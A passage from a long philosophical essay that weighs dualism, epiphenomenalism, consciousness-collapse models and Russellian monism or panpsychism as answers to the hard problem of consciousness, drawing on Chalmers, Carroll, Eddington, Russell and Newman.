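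Hartle's model doesn't explain why handling information in this way should feel like anything. If most people have a distinctive feeling of time passing, as Shardlow's participants reported, the model can explain their reports and how they use those reports, but explaining the feeling itself is part of the hard problem.

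## What does it cost to add fundamental mental properties?

If no description of a brain, or of Hartle's robot, explains why handling information should feel like anything, one can stop trying to derive experience from physics and treat it as basic. Chalmers proposed this in 1995 and compared it to what happened in nineteenth-century physics. James Clerk Maxwell and others couldn't explain electromagnetism by the mechanical processes they already knew, so they added charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things, along with new laws. Chalmers wants to add experience in the same way and to look for *psychophysical laws*, which would specify which physical systems have experiences and what they are like.

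In this version, the new laws supplement the laws of physics without interfering with them. They wouldn't explain why experience exists, but physics doesn't explain why matter exists either, and we don't count that against physics. Chalmers calls the view *naturalistic dualism*.

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, finds the comparison with charge misleading. Particles with opposite charges move in opposite directions in an electric field, so charge affects what happens, whereas experience in Chalmers's version need not affect anything. An elementary particle also keeps its charge for as long as it exists, but experiences come and go. Chalmers can accept the first difference, because he doesn't add experience to explain how things move. In his 1997 reply to critics, he wrote that experience is itself something to be explained, and that if nothing more basic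 explains it, we have to take it as irreducible, as physicists do with space and time. That is a reason to treat experience as fundamental, but it doesn't settle what experience does.

### Chalmers's candidate principles

Chalmers suggests three principles. The first, *structural coherence*, links experience with what he calls awareness, meaning information that is directly available for controlling behaviour, including speech. The two always occur together, and their structures match. For example, the colours we experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system analyses light along three corresponding dimensions. A neuroscientist could use the principle to infer part of the structure of a bat's experience from the bat's brain. The principle doesn't cover everything about experience, because we can imagine two people whose experiences of red and green are swapped but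 have the same structure.

According to the second principle, *organizational invariance*, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences. Chalmers takes this to imply that replacing all the neurons in a brain with silicon chips that interacted in the same way would leave the experiences unchanged.

He argues for it by supposing the opposite, that a brain of neurons experiences red where its silicon counterpart experiences blue. If engineers turned one into the other a few neurons at a time, two neighbouring systems in the series would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. If the engineers installed the second system's silicon circuit in the first, next to the neural circuit it would replace, with a switch between them, each flip of the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue or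 back. But both circuits do the same job, so the person would never notice or say that anything had changed. Chalmers thinks this is logically possible but too implausible to believe.

The argument assumes that people who are paying attention notice large changes in their experience. Almost everyone believes this, but if experience has no effects, it is hard to see why it should be true.

Chalmers offers only the third principle as a possible basic law. Information, in the engineer's sense, consists of differences between possible states, and a physical system carries it when those differences affect what happens next. Because the same pattern of differences appears in the brain's processing and in experience, Chalmers suggests that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He leaves open whether this is true of all information. If it is, even a thermostat might have a very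 simple experience. He describes the proposal as more of an idea than a theory.

### The exclusion argument

Someone touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls their hand away. The best-known objection to dualism, which philosophers associate especially with Jaegwon Kim, asks what the pain contributed:

1. The pain caused the hand to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (*causal closure*), so the movement had one.
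3. The movement didn't have two separate sufficient causes, in the way a death does if two bullets hit the heart at once.
4. Therefore, the pain was not something separate from the physical cause.

If some physical events happen by chance, the second premise has to be that earlier physical events fix the probabilities of those events, and the conclusion still follows.

A dualist has to reject one of the premises. Rejecting the third means that every action we do because of an experience also has a second cause that would have been enough on its own, so the hand would have moved without the pain. Few dualists choose this. Rejecting the first leads to *epiphenomenalism*, the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. Rejecting the second leads to *interactionism*, the view that experiences act on the body and physics alone doesn't account for everything the body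 does.

Carroll gives the evidence for closure. What he calls the Core Theory combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak gravitational fields. It doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but within its range, its equation determines how any arrangement of particles, including a brain, will develop, apart from the chance outcomes of quantum measurements. Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions that transfer up to about 100 billion electronvolts of energy, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100 electronvolts. Carroll argues that experiments would have revealed any unknown force strong enough to affect neurons long ago.

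Those experiments involve a few particles at a time, and none was done inside a thinking person. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, the physicist Don Page (2020) concluded that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll replies to this sort of doubt that what a particle does depends only on conditions at the point where it is, and that a brain is almost empty by the standards of particle physics. Divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength (a few trillionths of a metre), a brain has fewer than one particle per 100,000 cubes. An electron in a brain is therefore not in a physically unusual situation. This makes closure a well-supported extrapolation, though not an observed fact.

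### If experience does nothing

An epiphenomenalist can accept all of Carroll's physics but faces what Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, called the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*. If physics is closed, there is a physical explanation of why people say "it hurts", why they believe they are in pain, and why Chalmers wrote a book about experience, and experience plays no part in any of these explanations. This is the basis for the debunking argument against our right to believe in experience at all.

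Chalmers replies that we know our own experiences by being directly *acquainted* with them, not through their effects. We know about distant things, such as a fire behind a hill, through their effects on us, so we can always doubt whether something else was the cause. A person in pain is acquainted with the pain itself, and this justifies their belief that they are in pain, whatever caused the belief. The pain is also part of what the belief is about, since the person thinks of it as "*this* feeling". A zombie has no such feeling, so it has neither the same belief nor the same evidence.

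This reply is plausible for a pain someone is feeling now, but people also know that they had toothache yesterday. They are no longer acquainted with that pain, and on this view it had no effect on their memory. An epiphenomenalist can compare the memory to a falling barometer, which is a reliable sign of a storm, though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, one brain state might cause both the toothache and the memory of it. That would make memories reliable, as long as there is a law connecting such brain states with pain. But the evidence for any such law consists of memories and reports of experiences, so the epiphenomenalist has to trust those memories and reports before having a reason to.

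On this reply, the experience also doesn't explain the spoken words. Carroll thinks this makes the view undermine itself. People became interested in non-physical accounts because introspection convinced them that they had experiences, but a zombie would say the same about itself, so introspection looks unreliable. Chalmers can answer that Carroll counts only what the zombie says, and that a person has evidence the zombie lacks. If so, that evidence never influenced anyone's decision to become a dualist, at least as far as the decision is a physical process in the brain. This is consistent, but strange for dualists to have to believe about their own reasons.

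*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses this oddity to argue that experience must have effects. When a system develops deterministically, the information in its final state was already in its starting state. If zombies talk about experience without having any, the information in their talk must therefore come from a specially arranged starting state, and such *fine-tuning* is suspicious. The paper derives a test for computers from this argument. One simulates a computer that says it is conscious, but removes any special arrangement from its starting state. If the simulated computer no longer says it is conscious, the original computer's statements were probably genuine.

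The argument works only if brains need help from experience to produce this talk. If an ordinary mechanism produces it, like the one Chalmers described for a system that can sort fruit by colour but can't say how, a zombie whose brain works as ours does needs no special arrangement. Illusionists and epiphenomenalists both expect such a mechanism. The test might show that a system's statements had no physical source within it, but that would already be evidence against closure.

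### If experience acts, what has to change?

Interactionists avoid the paradox because they hold that pain causes people to say "it hurts", but they then have to say where physics goes wrong. Carroll doesn't rule this out. He says a serious proposal would have to be as precise as any other new physics, and he sketches some forms it could take.

One possible change to physics is that the masses or charges of particles depend on the mental situation they are in, which would change the speed of chemical reactions in the brain. Another is that experience alters the probabilities of quantum outcomes. Normally each possible outcome has a number called an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the probability (the *Born rule*). Under the altered rule, the probability would also depend on some mental quantity. Carroll rules out a simpler idea, that each electron has its own mental state, which can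 vary between happy and sad. Physicists have to count all the states an electron can be in when they calculate how electrons scatter, and an extra pair of states would give results that clearly conflict with experiment.

People have objected since the seventeenth century that a mind acting on matter would violate the conservation of energy. In Carroll's version, changing a particle's mass or charge would create or destroy energy unless some "mental sector" made up the difference. But by a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918, energy is conserved if the laws governing a system don't change over time. A mind that intervened at some moments and not at others would break that condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a mind. General relativity creates a further difficulty, because Einstein's equations can hold only if energy and momentum balance at every point. Interactionists must therefore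 either say that the mind has energy to exchange with matter or revise the theory of gravity too.

People can also exaggerate how much physics we would have to give up. Carroll wrote in 2011 that a non-physical mind acting on the body would overthrow everything we think modern physics has taught us. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) replies with examples of physics that it would be startling to lose because of something that happens in brains, such as the spin-statistics theorem, a standard result about how to treat different kinds of particle.

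Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, rejects the choice. He suggests that the cosmos as a whole has mental properties, including goals, which explain why the laws of physics are as they are. Adding these properties would not require changing the known laws or violating closure. But they belong to the cosmos, so we would need a further argument to show that one person's pain at a stove moves that person's hand.

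### Could experience collapse quantum states?

*Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) contains the most detailed proposal for where experience could act in physics. In textbook quantum mechanics, measurements collapse quantum states, but the theory doesn't define "measurement". In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that a measurement happens when a conscious being observes something. Chalmers and McQueen point out that physicists reject this idea because it seems to require dualism, while philosophers reject dualism because physics seems to leave no room for nonphysical causes. If experience causes collapse, neither objection is a reason to reject the two ideas together.

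In their account, experience resists being in a *superposition*, a quantum state that combines several possibilities. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of being in place A and being in place B. A detector that interacts with it goes into a superposition too, as do the eye and early visual areas of someone who looks at the detector. Once the superposition reached the brain states that go with experience, the person would be in a superposition of seeing "A" and seeing "B". Instead, the whole system collapses at that point, and the person, the detector and the electron all end up with A or all end up with B.

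The simplest version forbids superpositions of experiences entirely, and it fails because of the *quantum Zeno effect*. A quantum state can get from one definite condition to another only by passing through superpositions of the two, so constantly forcing it into a definite condition stops it from changing. Suppose that a brain, left alone, would pass from a sleeping state to a waking state in one second, and that in this simple model the probability of finding it still asleep after t seconds is cos²(πt/2). If N evenly spaced checks during that second each force it to be definitely asleep or definitely awake, the probability that every check finds it asleep is

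(cos²(π/2N))ᴺ

The chance that the state has not changed is zero with a single check at the end, but 78% with ten checks, 97.6% with a hundred and 99.8% with a thousand. If the checking is continuous, the brain never changes and, as Chalmers and McQueen put it, nobody could ever wake up from a nap.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore let experiences enter superpositions that are unstable. The two possibilities behave like gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a coin toss until one has everything. The first gambler wins 60% of the time, and likewise each experience has the probability of remaining that the Born rule gives it. The superposition collapses faster the more the experiences differ. To measure the difference, they borrow from integrated information theory, which assigns every conscious state a mathematical structure as well as an amount of consciousness. They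 need the structure because seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one may involve equal amounts of consciousness, and a superposition of the two would then never collapse if collapse depended only on the amount.

This can be tested in principle. Two possibilities in a superposition can interfere, as waves do, and a collapse would destroy the interference. Physicists have observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so nothing that simple can have an experience that quickly causes collapse. The standard version of integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness even to two units that affect each other. If a quantum computer held such a pair in a superposition and the interference persisted, the standard theory and rapid collapse could not both be right. A quantum logic gate built in 2016 came close to this test, but its two bits didn't feed back into each other,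 so they aren't conscious according to the theory. Chalmers and McQueen expect the simple combination of the two ideas to fail, and say they could respond by setting a higher threshold for consciousness. The decisive experiment, looking for interference in an isolated human being, may never be feasible.

Collapses also can't be too frequent or too violent, because they tend to release a little heat. For theories in which collapse has nothing to do with experience, physicists have considered using a German cave that stays at 9°C all year to put an upper bound on this heat. How anyone could do this for a brain is much less clear.

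*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of recent work, calls the idea that consciousness causes collapse discredited, and says Wigner gave it up after learning of H. Dieter Zeh's work on what physicists now call decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings hides the interference between the parts of a superposition. Decoherence explains why nobody sees a detector in two states at once, but on its own it doesn't select one outcome. It removes a motive for Chalmers and McQueen's model but doesn't refute it, because the two are compatible.

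The model has more serious problems. Wigner thought that experience must cause collapse because he considered a superposition of experiences absurd, but the repaired version allows them. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that there may be something it is like to be in such a superposition, though nobody could notice or report it, and they consider this a significant drawback. The model also conflicts with relativity, as other collapse theories do.

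The view also gives experience a small role. Experience helps to select which of several actions someone takes, but the Born rule still determines the probability of each. If the brain state that goes with experience caused the collapse instead, people would behave in the same way and be just as likely to say "I am conscious". Chalmers and McQueen grant this, but answer that experience is the actual cause in our world. So their view makes experience one of the causes of what people say, but it doesn't explain why people talk about experience. They don't endorse the view, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, in which collapse doesn't occur.

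### Are the linking laws too complicated?

Both kinds of dualist need laws that lead from physical states to experiences. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote that he expected physicists to find new basic laws about simple things such as particles, but that he couldn't believe in a basic law about configurations of billions of neurons.

Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, develops this into a dilemma. Suppose the law is that anything with firing C-fibres is in pain. Firing C-fibres are a large-scale biological phenomenon, and such phenomena don't appear in basic laws, any more than life or the visual cortex does. One could replace "firing C-fibres" with a list of every particle arrangement that would count as firing C-fibres, but the list would be enormous and its items would have little in common. The physical side of the law is therefore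 either too high-level or too disunited for a basic law. Schaffer doesn't object to the mental side, so his argument doesn't depend on dualism being false.

A dualist can look for something more basic to put in the law, such as information or integrated information. Schaffer calls these versions "wild" because they combine dualism with other controversial claims, which makes them less likely to be true. Chalmers and McQueen's model shows what a precise law might involve. For a network of n on-off units, it uses 2²ⁿ⁺¹(2ⁿ − 1) mathematical operators to specify what collapses, which is 96 for two units and more than two billion for ten. A single recipe generates all the operators, so they aren't billions of separate laws, but the recipe is still much less simple than Maxwell's equations.

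### Why does pain go with avoidance?

If the laws linking brain states to experiences could have been different, it is surprising that our experiences fit our behaviour so well. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, give the example of an injury that causes a brain state X, which makes a person avoid whatever caused the injury. X goes with pain, which is bad and gives the person a reason to avoid it. But the laws could have linked X with pleasure, and linked pain with the brain state that makes people seek things out. People would then avoid what felt good and willingly cause pain to those they loved. Perception raises the same puzzle. The brain state that makes someone reach for a ball as if it were round goes with an experience of something round, but it could have gone with an experience of a triangle or of random static.

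The puzzle extends beyond single sensations. *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, in Scientific American, notes that when historians explain why people voted as they did, they assume voters respond more or less rationally to their conscious beliefs and desires.

Cutter and Crummett argue that natural selection explains why injured animals have a state like X that makes them avoid harm, but not why X hurts, because selection acts on animals and not on the laws of nature. William James, writing in 1890, concluded instead that pain goes with harmful things because it affects behaviour, so selection could favour animals that felt it at the right times. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives James's argument as one of several reasons for "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" that there are new physical laws connected with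 consciousness.

James's argument is a problem for epiphenomenalists, but interactionism alone doesn't solve the puzzle. Suppose that pain made animals approach things and pleasure made them withdraw. Selection would then favour animals that felt pleasure when burned, because they would pull away. They would survive as well as we do, but with feelings opposite to ours. Interactionists can rule this out only if pain pushes us towards avoidance by its nature, and not because of a further law that could have been different. Mørch uses the evolutionary puzzle to argue for a view of this kind in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*.

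One could also deny that there is any coincidence by arguing that pain is bad only because we try to avoid it. On this view, if we had tried to avoid what we call pleasure, pleasure would have been bad instead. Cutter and Crummett ask readers to imagine a mind without a body that has exactly the experience of someone under torture. It can't avoid anything, yet its experience still seems bad. They conclude that harmony is evidence for God, or at least for a universe that is somehow directed towards what is valuable.

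In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises an even earlier question, which is why the linking laws produce any experience from the states the universe has. If the laws had linked experience only to a kind of particle that never existed, for example, there would have been no experience.

How surprising this is depends on how likely the other pairings were, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to possible laws of nature. But dualists can't easily dismiss the question, since their arguments assume that brain states could have occurred without the experiences that accompany them. Epiphenomenalists also have to explain how they know that our world is harmonious. People in the reversed world would have brains like ours and would insist that their pains hurt, so the explanation again depends on acquaintance.

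### What physicalists pay

Physicalists who accept that there is a hard problem say that pain is a certain brain state but admit that nobody can derive this from the physical facts. Chalmers argued in 1995 that such physicalists gain little, because they too need principles connecting brain states with experiences and must treat those principles as basic in their explanations, which would give their theory much the same structure as his.

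The explanations may look alike, but they differ about causes. If pain is the brain state, then pain moves the hand and makes the person say "it hurts", with no second cause and no change to physics, so all three premises of the exclusion argument can be true. An identity also isn't a law of nature, so it doesn't have to concern simple things. Nobody objects that "water is H₂O" is too complicated to be a basic law. Schaffer instead says that the brain state *grounds* the pain, meaning that the pain exists in virtue of it, but he avoids Smart's objection in a similar way.

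Jackson argued that the identity between water and H₂O follows from the full physical account, but the identity physicalists claim between pain and a brain state doesn't. Physicalists who say, with Block, that identities need no explanation therefore have to say so about one that people still want explained.

Physicalists differ in how well they can explain harmony. Some think that pain just is whatever makes us avoid harm, so for them it is unsurprising that pain goes with avoidance. Others rely on an identity between pain and a physical state that can't be derived. They can say that this state could never have been pleasure, but they can't explain why it is the painful one, because they can't derive the identity. Cutter and Crummett think that their argument also works against physicalists, and it has some force against this second group.

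Dualists need connections between brain states and experiences that are just as underivable as the physicalist's, and they must also accept either that experience has no effects or that physics is wrong about what happens in brains. This extra commitment is a good reason to prefer physicalism if an underivable identity makes sense. Someone who finds it unintelligible that a pain could *be* the firing of neurons will think that physicalists avoid the commitment by leaving the pain out.

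## Are the costs lower if experience is the inner nature of matter?

Dualists have to choose between experience that has no physical effects and a revised physics because they add experience to a physical world that is already complete without it. Russellian monists deny that the physical world is complete without experience. They think physics describes the structure of matter but not the thing that has this structure, which is experience or something that constitutes experience. A neuroscientist who describes a brain in pain would then already be describing the pain, but only its structure.

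In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) recommends the view as a way to accept both the conceivability of zombies, which counts against physicalism, and causal closure, which counts against dualism. After setting ordinary physicalism aside, he divides his confidence about equally between this view and a dualism in which conscious subjects are fundamental entities.

### The argument from structure

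As the example of schmass showed, physics specifies what mass does, or the *mass role*, but leaves open which property plays that role. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out that physicists define an electric charge as something that exerts electric force, and electric force as something that moves an electric charge. The definitions in Einstein's theory of gravity form a longer circle. The theory derives gravitational potentials from the intervals between events, which physicists measure with scales and clocks. Scales and clocks consist of matter, which embodies mass, momentum and stress, and the theory defines these in terms of the potentials. Eddington compared this to the nursery rhyme "The House that Jack Built", except that the verses lead back to the beginning and never reach Jack. He thought the only way out was for somebody, whom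 he called Mr. X, to interrupt and say that he knows what matter is.

The argument from structure goes like this:

1. Physics describes only structure and dynamics.
2. Things that stand in relations must have some nature of their own besides those relations.
3. Experience is the only such nature we know directly.
4. We shouldn't suppose that matter has an unknown kind of nature if a known kind would do.
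5. So the nature of matter is probably experience, or something closely related to it.

Much of this goes back to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that we know physical things by inference from our perceptions. Someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that their causes also differ and form a series that corresponds to pitch, but not what the causes are like in themselves. In a passage quoted by the mathematician Newman in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Russell recommends that our attitude to the physical world be "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties". Newman likens such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture.

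Eddington was less cautious. He thought that when physicists describe the activity of matter in a brain, they are describing, in measurements, certain aspects of a mind's activity. A chemist can infer that a person's brain contains carbon, but that is no more the whole of the person than a voice on the telephone is. Eddington concluded that the background of all physics is mental. He called this background "mind-stuff", though according to the Gifford Archives' summary of the lectures his book was based on, he admitted that he chose both "mind" and "stuff" tendentiously.

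Premise 4 is a weak basis for a conclusion about all matter, because brains are a tiny part of the matter in the universe and the only part anyone could claim to know from the inside. Premise 3 is also open to the objection Loar made about pain, that knowing something directly need not reveal what it consists of.

### How much does structure tell us?

Newman found Russell's division of knowledge attractive, but he showed that if we knew *only* the structure of the world, we would know almost nothing about it.

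Suppose Alice knows Bob, Bob knows Carol, Carol knows Ted and Ted knows Alice, but Alice and Carol are strangers, and so are Bob and Ted. Four dots on a circle, each joined by a line to its two neighbours, have the same structure as this group, because we can match each person to a different dot so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots.

Now take four pebbles and match them to the dots in any way at all. Say that two pebbles have the relation R when a line joins their dots. The pebbles, ordered by R, have the structure of the four acquaintances. The same trick works for any structure W with n members. If f matches those members one to one with any n things, we can define

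f(x) R f(y) if and only if x and y are related in W

and those n things then have the structure W. The statement that there is *some* relation that gives the world structure W is therefore true of any world that contains the right number of things, and that number is all it tells us.

Newman argues that excluding artificial relations, as R may seem to be, isn't enough. He imagines four events that we have named a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. This relation is trivial, but we haven't just made it up by listing pairs. Russell couldn't exclude it by saying that physics describes the *important* relations, because if we know nothing about the relations except which things they join, we have no standard of importance. Newman suggests that we must know at least one relation directly, which he calls causal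 proximity. Two events have it, roughly, when they are neighbours in space and time.

Russell readily conceded the point. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he could do so because he already believed that people perceive some relations. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways of reading the objection. On the first, a theory claims only that some relations or other fit a pattern, in which case we know only how many things there are. On the second, the theory picks out the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, and what we know is far from trivial.

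Newman's objection supports one part of Russellian monism, the claim that there is more to the world than pure structure. But the addition he asks for is a relation between events, and a physicalist could accept causal or spatial relations as basic without mentioning experience.

This may also answer a newer argument. In *What makes you an observer?*, Stoica (2025) argues that if structure alone made something conscious, the memories in an observer's brain would not correlate with the outside world. We do know things about the world, so he infers that matter has an intrinsic essence, which makes observers sentient. But a memory of a ball may match the ball because the ball caused it, in which case structure leaves out causation rather than an intrinsic essence.

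### Structure with nothing beneath it

Premise 2 says that relations need things with natures of their own. *Ontic structural realists*, such as James Ladyman and Don Ross, reject this. They think that the physical world consists entirely of structure, and that people expect something underneath it because they are used to thinking about objects like tables and stones. Chalmers considers such views respectable, though he reports Russell's complaint that all things would then "merely be each others' washing".

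Eddington, oddly, provides some of the best material for structural realists. He imagined that we inherited our immense respect for substance from an ancestor who reached for a branch and missed it. When he tried to work out what he wanted from a concrete thing beyond its measurable properties, he noticed only that his fingers had tightened.

But Eddington also described a difficulty for the structural realist. Imagine a world, Utopia, that obeys all our laws of nature and has better stars and cities, but doesn't exist. No test within physics could show that its matter was unreal. Scales made of that matter would give wrong measurements, but physicists couldn't detect the error without first showing that the matter was unreal. Eddington thought the real world differs from Utopia in that it interacts with consciousness. A structural realist needs some other way to tell a physical world from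 a mathematical object with the same structure. The physicist Max Tegmark denies that they differ and holds that every mathematical structure exists physically. A more common answer is that in a physical world things cause other things to happen. But a mathematical object could have causation too if causation is only a further pattern. If it is more than a pattern, the structural realist has admitted something besides structure, though nothing yet shows that it is experience.

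### Experience or its ingredients?

Russellian monists disagree about what the natures of fundamental things are like. *Panpsychists* hold that at least some fundamental physical things, such as quarks or photons, have experiences. Although the word literally means that everything has a mind, Chalmers notes that panpsychists needn't think the Eiffel Tower or the number two has one. He expects a quark's experiences, if it has any, to be much simpler than seeing red.

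*Panprotopsychists* hold that fundamental things have *protophenomenal* properties. There is nothing it is like to have one, but enough of them in the right arrangement constitute an experience. Ordinary physicalists also think that unconscious parts make up a conscious person, so Chalmers adds two conditions to distinguish panprotopsychism from their view. Protophenomenal properties must be distinct from structure, and someone who knew all about them and the structure must be able to work out a priori which experiences they constitute.

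Both versions rely on the exception Chalmers built into his two-dimensional argument. He distinguishes *structural zombies*, which match us in structure but may differ in their underlying natures, from *categorical zombies*, which match us in both and still have no experience. He thinks people who imagine zombies imagine the structural kind, because nobody knows which underlying natures to hold fixed. A Russellian monist can accept that structural zombies are possible and deny that categorical ones are even conceivable.

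### Does the pain move the hand?

A Russellian monist can agree with Carroll that when someone pulls their hand off a hot stove, every particle moves as physics predicts. The monist adds that the properties playing the mass and charge roles in those particles are experiences or ingredients of experience. If the pain consists of such properties, it moves the hand through them without a new force or a second cause, just as a billiard ball moves another ball through its particles.

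Causal closure still holds as long as "physical" covers the properties that play causal roles as well as the roles themselves. The experiments that support closure don't count against this, because they measure the behavior of particles, not their inner nature.

But if different natures, with no connection to experience, had played the same roles, the hand would have moved in the same way and its owner would still have said "it hurts". In *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, Coleman and Alter discuss a related challenge from Robert Howell, who adapts Kim's exclusion argument against Russellian monism.

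A monist can answer the charge that experience does nothing by comparing it to the brass in a key. A steel key of the same shape would open the same lock, but the brass still does something, since a shape can't open anything unless some material has it. That is a fair answer, but the key's shape is what explains why it opens this lock. In the same way, experience would be part of what moves the hand, but the fact that it *hurts* wouldn't explain why the hand moves away from the stove.

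Chalmers mentions a version of the view that could do better, in which natures and roles are so closely connected that we can't conceive of pain without its tendency to produce certain behaviour. Mørch used this idea to explain why pain goes with avoidance. But physics assigns roles to particles, and avoidance isn't one of those roles. The natures of particles would have to combine into a pain that tends to make us withdraw, and nobody knows how they could combine into a pain at all.

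### Many specks and one visual field

When you watch a white ball cross a blue sky, you see the ball and the sky together. Even if one of the many particles in your brain experienced a speck of white and another a speck of blue, neither would see white against blue. The *combination problem* is to explain what more it takes for someone to see the whole scene.

In 1890 William James raised the problem of how small experiences could combine into a larger one. He asked readers to take a sentence of twelve words, give one word each to twelve men, and let each man think hard about his own. However closely the men stand together, he argued, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. If a hundred feelings were packed together and a new feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a totally new fact that nobody could have deduced from the hundred.

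In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers turns this into a zombie argument. Let PP be all the truths about fundamental physical things, including the truths about their experiences, and let Q be the truth that some person is conscious. It seems conceivable that PP is true and Q is false. If what is conceivable is possible, the experiences of fundamental physical things don't constitute ours. Panpsychists who rejected physicalism because zombies are conceivable would find it hard to object.

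Even if small subjects could make a larger one, two difficulties would remain. One is that physics has only a handful of fundamental properties, so there should be only a handful of basic qualities to go with them, and these have to yield every colour, smell and sound. Red and white can make pink when one subject is aware of both in the same place, but one particle's red and another's white don't obviously make anything. A panpsychist could suppose that every colour and smell exists at the basic level, but most of those qualities would then be idle again, with no physical role. They could avoid this if many different qualities could play the same role, but that would make the basic level of the world far more complicated than physics suggests.

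The other difficulty, which Chalmers considers one of the most powerful, is about structure. If the natures of particles have the same structure as their physical properties, and combine in the same way, the result should have the structure of a brain. But a visual field containing a round white patch surrounded by blue has a very different structure from electrical and chemical activity in folded tissue. Parts of the brain do form maps of the visual field, but Chalmers thinks the maps are too unlike it to help. He suggests that experience follows the structure of the *information* in the brain, which is a much better match. It is then unclear why tiny experiences should combine according to that structure, which is a rather arbitrary selection from everything going on in the brain. A dualist could add a law that makes them combine this way, but Russellian monists wanted to do without such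 laws.

### Fusion, a cosmic mind and unfelt qualities

One answer is that small subjects *fuse* and cease to exist separately. William Seager, who named the combination problem, has defended this idea. It fits some of quantum mechanics, in which two entangled particles can lose their separate states and share one. But a fused subject would have to be the inner nature of a fused physical thing, and there seems to be no stable entanglement on the scale of a brain. A large entangled state would also have a quite different structure from a visual field. If minds fuse without any matching fusion in physics, special laws must produce the new subjects, and the exclusion argument applies to those subjects just as it does to the dualist's.

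Philip Goff has proposed that small subjects stay separate but a special relation bonds their experiences into one. Chalmers finds this promising and asks which physical relation it could be. If the relation is one like distance, which connects everything to everything else, the whole universe may bond into a single subject. If it connects only some pairs, there may be countless overlapping subjects but none the size of a person.

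One can also start with a single subject, the whole cosmos. This removes the need to build large minds out of small ones, but leaves the reverse problem of how one mind contains many. If Alice and Ted were each identical to the cosmic subject, they would have the same experiences, but she has a toothache and he doesn't. If they are only parts of it, we need to explain how part of its experience becomes the separate point of view of someone unaware of the rest.

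Panprotopsychists have no small subjects to combine. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Sam Coleman defends a version of panprotopsychism called *panqualityism*, according to which the world ultimately consists of qualities like those we experience, but that can exist without anyone experiencing them. The whiteness of the ball would then be made of ingredients that are already qualities. Panqualityists still need to explain how anyone becomes *aware* of these qualities. Coleman has given a functional account, in which awareness consists in what a system does with a quality. Chalmers replies that we can conceive of all those functions and qualities without any awareness, so the hard problem returns.

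Chalmers compares the Russellian monist's task to juggling seven balls with both hands tied behind one's back. Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that other theories have similar trouble explaining how experiences form a unified whole, and that we may all be ignorant of some key facts about how minds combine. Mendelovici's comparison is fair to physicalists, who also have to explain how particles make up a visual field and have fewer properties to work with. It is less fair to dualists, who can treat a person's whole visual field as basic and connect it to the brain by a law of nature.

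Russellian monism therefore faces less serious difficulties than dualism only if this problem can be solved without adding new laws. Without such a solution, the view either makes human experience a further ingredient of the world, which raises all of dualism's problems about causation, or leaves it unexplained.

### Could one addition fill three gaps?

The view would be easier to justify if the same addition also solved other problems. Jochen Szangolies claims that this one addition supplies three things missing from physics: experience, the present, and how one event brings about the next.

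Eddington anticipated the idea in a footnote. He remarked that most of us take the world to have a dynamic quality, that instrument readings apparently do not show this quality, and that our only insight into it is the feeling of "becoming" in our own consciousness. He added that people commonly attribute becoming to lifeless matter, though it would be absurd to attribute reasoning to it.

The case for including causation is reasonable but incomplete. The law for the thrown ball connects its states at different times, but nothing in it shows one state *producing* another. When a pain makes us pull away or an effort moves a heavy door, we seem to feel something being brought about. If matter has a nature of the same general kind, there may be more to causation than regular sequence. The argument also assumes that such feelings reveal real production, which followers of David Hume deny. But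 the proposal at least offers the right type of thing, something that could hold between any two successive events.

The present is different, because it is supposed to belong to only one moment. Suppose that everything in the ball's history has an inner nature. Let w be the history as physics describes it, and w* the same history with all the natures filled in. The natures at t = 1 and t = 3 are both part of w*. "The ball is rising now" is true at (w*, 1) and false at (w*, 3), just as it was with w. A list of the natures at every value of t contains no more information about the current value of t than the formula for the ball's height does.

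The result is the same if the inner natures of matter are experiences of becoming. The watcher feels time passing at t = 1 and again at t = 3, and each time the feeling seems to be happening now. Such natures might fill the gap in Hartle's account of "now", which explains why a creature uses the word but not why time feels as if it passes. A B-theorist could accept all of this and still deny that either moment is objectively present.

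This resembles List's point that someone reading a dualist's longer inventory of facts still couldn't tell from it which person they are. DeBrota and List apply the point to views that give matter an inner aspect, because these also only add to the inventory of one objective world. They cite Nagel, who thought it just as hard to see how a mental substance with subjective properties could be part of the objective world as to see how a physical substance with them could be.

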